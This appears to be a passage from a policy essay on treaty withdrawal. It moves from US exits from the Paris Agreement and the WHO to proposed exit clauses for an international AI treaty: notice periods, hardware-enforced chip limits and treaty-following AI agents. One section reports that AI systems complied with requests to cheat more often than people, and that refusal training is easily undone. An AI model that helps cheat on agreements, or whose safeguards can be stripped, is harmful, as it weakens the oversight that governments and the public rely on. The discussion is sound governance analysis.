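Leaving an agreement can also change what voters think of it. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe surveys in the United States and Argentina. In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, they told randomly chosen groups of Americans one of three things: that experts expected the country to leave the Paris Agreement, that experts expected it to stay, or that experts were unsure. People who expected an exit supported the agreement less, and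 the effect was clearest among Republicans.

The researchers surveyed some of the same people again after Trump announced the exit on January 20. The share of Republicans who supported the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. Everyone in this second round had been exposed to the news, so other events in those weeks may have contributed to the drop. But the earlier experiment, which randomly assigned what people read, found a change in the same direction. Respondents' beliefs about climate change hardly changed.

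This makes a lasting return harder. A president can rejoin Paris acting alone, but both parties will keep an agreement only if some Republicans support it, and each exit appears to reduce that support. Opinion abroad changed less. In Argentina, news of the American exit slightly weakened concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement.

### A great power that leaves repeatedly

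These studies average over many countries, most of which seldom leave agreements, so they are weaker evidence about a state that leaves several major ones within a decade and returns to some in between. Schmidt found a stronger effect when he counted only each country's first exit than when he included every exit, so each further withdrawal may do less damage. That would be reassuring if partners had learned to tolerate exits, but less so if they had already lost most of their trust in the country.

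Partners also cannot easily avoid the United States, because few governments can do without American markets, banks or military power. The European Union agreed to a trade framework with Trump six months after he gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. China set up an AI dialogue with him in 2026, and Iran signed a memorandum with him even though he had abandoned its last nuclear deal. Counting new agreements would therefore show little damage in any of these cases.

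An exit may instead lead other states to demand better terms in later agreements, as when Iran sought a guarantee from Biden and secured early relief in 2026. Schmidt's data record whether a state ratified a treaty but not what it demanded first, so they would not show this effect.

The recent exits may also differ from those in the data, which for organizations stop in 2022. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call Trump's list of 66 bodies unprecedented, although only a handful are formal organizations of the kind they study. The United States belongs to about 90 of those and remains in the most powerful, including the UN itself and the World Bank. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that future exits may not follow the historical pattern.

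For most of the period these studies cover, a partner government could reasonably assume that an American commitment would outlast the president who made it. A government that now expects the next president to leave the agreement has reason to value only what the United States can deliver before the next inauguration, and to hold back its own concessions until then.

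## Exit clauses proposed for an AI treaty, tested against the record

A government that doubts that an American promise will outlast the president who made it can ask for stricter exit terms as well as earlier rewards. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi Jinping set up in 2026 has no withdrawal clause, and there is not yet a binding treaty limiting AI development. But researchers have proposed exit terms for such a treaty in enough detail to compare them with what presidents did under older treaties.

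*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that governments unsure how an agreement will turn out are more willing to join, and to accept deeper commitments, if they can leave easily. Once the treaty is in force, however, easy exit tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members who expect their partners to leave also have less reason to spend money on complying. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which analyzes the withdrawal terms of 86 agreements, also treats such terms as an incentive to join.

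Helfer warns that very strict exit terms may prevent an agreement, or lead members to violate it when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. An open withdrawal at least warns the other members. The Soviet Union gave no such warning when it stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it.

Most negotiators compromise with a lock-in period, a notice period or both. Helfer argues that a lock-in period secures some initial cooperation and a notice period gives members time to renegotiate. Trump used the time this way at the Universal Postal Union, cancelling his exit after winning lower costs. The notice period at the WHO kept the United States in the organization in 2021 for a different reason, which is that Trump lost the 2020 election before the period ended.

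### Twelve months or four

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would prohibit training an AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and require approval for training runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

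The treaty would have unlimited duration. A party could leave on 12 months' notice under a supreme-interests clause much like the one in the ABM Treaty, but it would not have to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision.

Scher and colleagues add a condition they did not readily find in older treaties. During the notice period, the leaving state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. It must put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or permanently disable them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers.

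The proposal argues that one country's exit could start a race, so the treaty needs barriers to leaving, and that a one-year delay gives the leaving state time to dismantle its equipment. It cites North Korea as a warning because the country left the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

There is some precedent for treaty obligations that continue after a state decides to leave. Helfer notes that a state that withdraws from the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound by them until peace. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves. But neither obligation requires a state to give up a whole industry.

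*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same exit clause but different supervision. Its 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspected secret site by majority vote. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council begins with only the United States and China and needs consensus to order an inspection. A departing United States would stay on that council during its notice period, so it could block inspections of its own suspected sites.

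Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to a similar limit on training, but a few weaker countries have stayed outside. One of them acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Finke chose the shorter time, which is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample of 86 agreements, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

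Finke's treaty would also end after five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop advanced AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty had a clause that let members withdraw after about 14 years, so it is better evidence for a long lock-in period than for having no exit. Omitting the clause also does not reliably keep members in, as Argentina's departure from the WHO showed.

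The two notice periods guard against different dangers. Finke wants members to be able to escape a limit that an outsider is ignoring, whereas Scher and colleagues want to protect the remaining members from one that leaves. If a new American president hostile to the treaty withdrew from it, four months' notice would give the remaining members little protection.

### A president who wants to leave on the first day

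Suppose an AI treaty enters into force on January 1, 2028, and a president who campaigned against it takes office on January 20, 2029, and gives notice of withdrawal as soon as the treaty allows. Trump's second administration moved almost that fast, notifying the WHO two days after taking office.

The table shows the earliest possible exit under five sets of terms. The Paris formula has a three-year lock-in, so the president could not give notice until January 1, 2031, and would then have to wait a year to leave. The last column uses the construction times Finke cites. It assumes that a rival has enough chips and that the treaty limits training but not construction.

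| Exit terms | Earliest exit | Wait after inauguration | What a rival could build meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | January 20, 2029 | None | Nothing new |
| Four months | May 20, 2029 | 4 months | One data center, at the fastest pace so far |
| Six months | July 20, 2029 | 6 months | The same, with two months left to use it |
| Twelve months | January 20, 2030 | 12 months | One gigawatt-scale site, at the fastest planned pace |
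| Paris formula | January 1, 2032 | Just over 35 months | Almost three such sites in succession, or more in parallel |

Even under the Paris formula, the exit would take effect more than a year before the president's term ended. With a four-year lock-in period followed by a year's notice, it would take effect on January 1, 2033, 19 days before the next inauguration. Finke's five-year treaty would expire on the same date, so the president could end it by refusing an extension, without using the withdrawal clause. The next president would then have no treaty to extend. Biden was able to extend New START because it still had 16 days left when he took office.

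A longer notice period could harm the United States if China were outside the treaty. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A 12-month notice period could therefore give China enough time to catch up, while four months probably would not. If China were a member, the limit would bind it too, and it could give notice a day after the United States did.

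Construction times are also a poor guide to what the departing country could do, because it would not have to build anything. Both proposals would let countries keep running existing AI models, so the United States would already have large data centers in operation. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 16, the largest allowed outside monitored facilities, would have to run nonstop for two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. A data center with 100,000 H100s, running at half its capacity, would reach that number in under six hours and could complete a run a hundred times larger in about 23 days.

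This is the best argument for requiring a leaving state to dismantle its equipment. But the American record suggests that a hostile president would ignore that requirement. Trump declared the WHO exit complete without paying the dues that Congress had required, and giving up most of the country's AI data centers would cost far more than those dues. The threat of military strikes against a country with nuclear weapons is also hard to believe. The requirement might still deter a president who had only mild objections to the treaty.

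A notice period also would not guarantee compliance while it lasted. Trump stopped cooperating with the WHO and the Paris agreement in January 2025, a year before either exit took effect. He avoided the wait under the INF Treaty by suspending it on the day he gave notice, citing a material breach by Russia. A president could do the same with an AI treaty by accusing China of secret training, and that accusation might be even harder for outsiders to check than the one about Russia's missile.

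### Where the comparison with older treaties fails

The United States put its first new missile-defense interceptor in a silo in 2004, more than two years after Bush gave notice of leaving the ABM Treaty, so the six months' notice covered only a small part of the time it took to build. By Finke's figures, however, a rival could finish a data center within a notice period for an AI treaty.

The treaty's limit on training computation would also become less effective over time. As researchers find better training methods, a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2029 could be much more capable than one trained with the same number in 2028. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such methods, but they acknowledge that some progress may be impossible to stop.

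The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lets members keep producing AI chips under monitoring, so a country could leave with more computing power than it had when it joined. They considered having chips destroyed instead. This would lengthen the "breakout time", meaning the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to do so, a measure negotiators also applied to Iran's nuclear program in 2015. They judged that the extra time was not clearly worth shutting off useful AI.

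A lapse in an AI treaty would also be harder to undo. The United States returned to the Paris agreement after 107 days outside, and the gap itself had little lasting effect on the climate. If a company trained a dangerous model during a similar gap, the model would still exist when the country returned. Anyone with access could copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had an easier job, because they could watch missiles being destroyed. But if no one had trained a dangerous model during the gap, the lapse could still be undone, because inspectors could count the chips again and resume monitoring.

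Private companies also matter more to an AI treaty, since they own most of the leading models and data centers. Finke expects that developers who thought a treaty would end soon would prepare for larger training runs and try to influence the decision on renewal. Foreign governments might not distinguish those preparations from official policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

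Dependence on companies could also make an American commitment more durable. If Congress wrote the limit on training into a statute, American companies would still have to obey it after a president left the treaty, though the president could enforce it weakly. A new president could revoke a limit set only by executive order on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. A statute would offer the least protection just after an election that gave the treaty's opponents both the presidency and Congress.

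### Limits built into the chips

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, which they call "type shift", is that a country's intentions can change with its leaders, so a costly signal from one government may be weak evidence of what the next one intends. A stronger commitment would make the feared action difficult or impossible, whoever was in office.

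*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such commitments with hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second processor could enforce a limit on training, and changing that limit could require digital signatures from several governments.

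The processor could also block the chip unless it regularly received a signed update, for example every three months. In the 2029 example, the other members might refuse to sign updates once the president gave notice on January 20. If the treaty allowed this, American chips would stop working by about April 20, a month before the end of even a four-month notice period. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, in which China and the United States could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters.

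In a milder version, a country would commit its chips to a rule for a fixed time, with no way to cancel early. Members would renew these commitments well before they expired, so if one failed to renew, the others would have warning. This would work like a notice period, except that compliance would no longer depend on the new president.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues expected the necessary security and verification methods to take several years to develop. Chips already in use might need seals and cameras instead, which are easier to defeat. Even a finished system would only delay the exit of a state that makes chips, because that state could start producing unrestricted ones.

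Foreign governments with control over a country's chips could also use it to coerce that country. China could threaten to withhold its signature during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, much as the United States used access to its banks to make European companies leave Iran. Petrie and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which chips without a current license would still perform small or previously approved tasks. They accept that governments might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and that such a system could be less stable than one that only verifies compliance.

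Their model also suggests that an agreement could be stable, with members choosing to stay, under three conditions. The first is that other members detect cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race to 75 percent or less. The second is that members believe an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The third is that they value winning less than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

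A rough calculation shows how a change of president could make the agreement unstable even if neither China's behavior nor the technology changes. If the existing balance of power has a value of 1 and defeat or catastrophe a value of 0, then at the limits of all three conditions racing is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as staying. For a president who sees no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, so leaving looks better.

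### Data centers in third countries

Scher and colleagues also suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal moved Iran's enriched uranium to Russia, and the Algiers Accords set aside some of Iran's money for American claimants.

It would be hard to find a host country willing to act against the United States. European governments opposed Trump's exit from the Iran deal but could not protect their companies from American sanctions. A country that relies on American troops or markets might hesitate to seize American data centers, and Washington would be unlikely to trust a country close to Beijing. The host's government could also change. And American companies and agencies would have to keep sensitive data and valuable models within reach of a foreign state.

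The arrangement would also lose its force if the new president could get chips and build replacements at home. At the construction speeds Finke cites, that might take four to twelve months, about as long as the proposed notice periods. Patell and Guest discuss a related idea, that the United States would place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. They doubt that even a large loss would stop an aggressive government that expected far greater gains from powerful AI.

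### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes building the treaty commitment into governments' AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that violated a designated treaty.

AI agents loyal only to their government could make it easier to cheat on a treaty. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but these agents would be less likely to do either. In experiments, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If governments could verify that their rivals' agents refused illegal orders, they might accept a treaty with fewer intrusive inspections.

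Treaty-following AI agents would help more against secret violations than against a lawful exit. They could refuse to carry out prohibited training during the notice period, but once it ended, the treaty would no longer bind their government and the training would not be a violation. The new administration could also retrain or replace the agents before then. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its refusal training.

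They also consider agents that would help build new AI systems only if those systems kept the same commitment. They think this would be extremely difficult and could be dangerous, because developers may need to correct a system's goals. Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal for treaty-following agents also leaves aside agents used by private companies, which would probably carry out much of the research and training that an AI treaty restricted.

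### Binding future voters

Suppose the treaty was the main issue in the 2028 election and the candidate who promised to leave it won. A 12-month notice period would delay the exit voters chose by a year. A five-year lock-in followed by a year's notice would prevent it for the whole presidential term. If China could shut off American chips, it could overrule the election indefinitely.

Every treaty limits later governments to some extent, and winning an election does not cancel a country's promises. Leaving an AI treaty can also limit future voters' choices, if it allows a company to build something that nobody can recall. But this defense of limits on leaving depends on the treaty makers' judgment of the danger, which could be wrong.

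Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They set the training thresholds low because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model. If researchers learned to control advanced AI sooner than expected, a treaty that nobody could leave might withhold the technology's benefits for years. Patell and Guest raise a similar concern about making an AI system's principles permanent, since the same technique could also preserve bad ones.

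A new government critical of the treaty could try to revise it instead of leaving. Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference every three years, which in the example would first meet in January 2031. But amendments would need consensus in the Executive Council, so China could veto any change the American president wanted. Under Finke's five-year limit, the treaty ends unless its members agree to continue, which makes it easier to correct a mistake but also easier to abandon a treaty that is working.

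A delay before leaving is easier to justify than a permanent barrier to leaving. A year's notice would give other countries time to prepare and Congress time to decide whether to object, without letting a foreign government make the final decision. When it approved the treaty, Congress could also require the president to get its consent before leaving, as it has required for NATO since 2023. A new president might challenge that requirement, but the dispute would be among officials whom American voters could replace.
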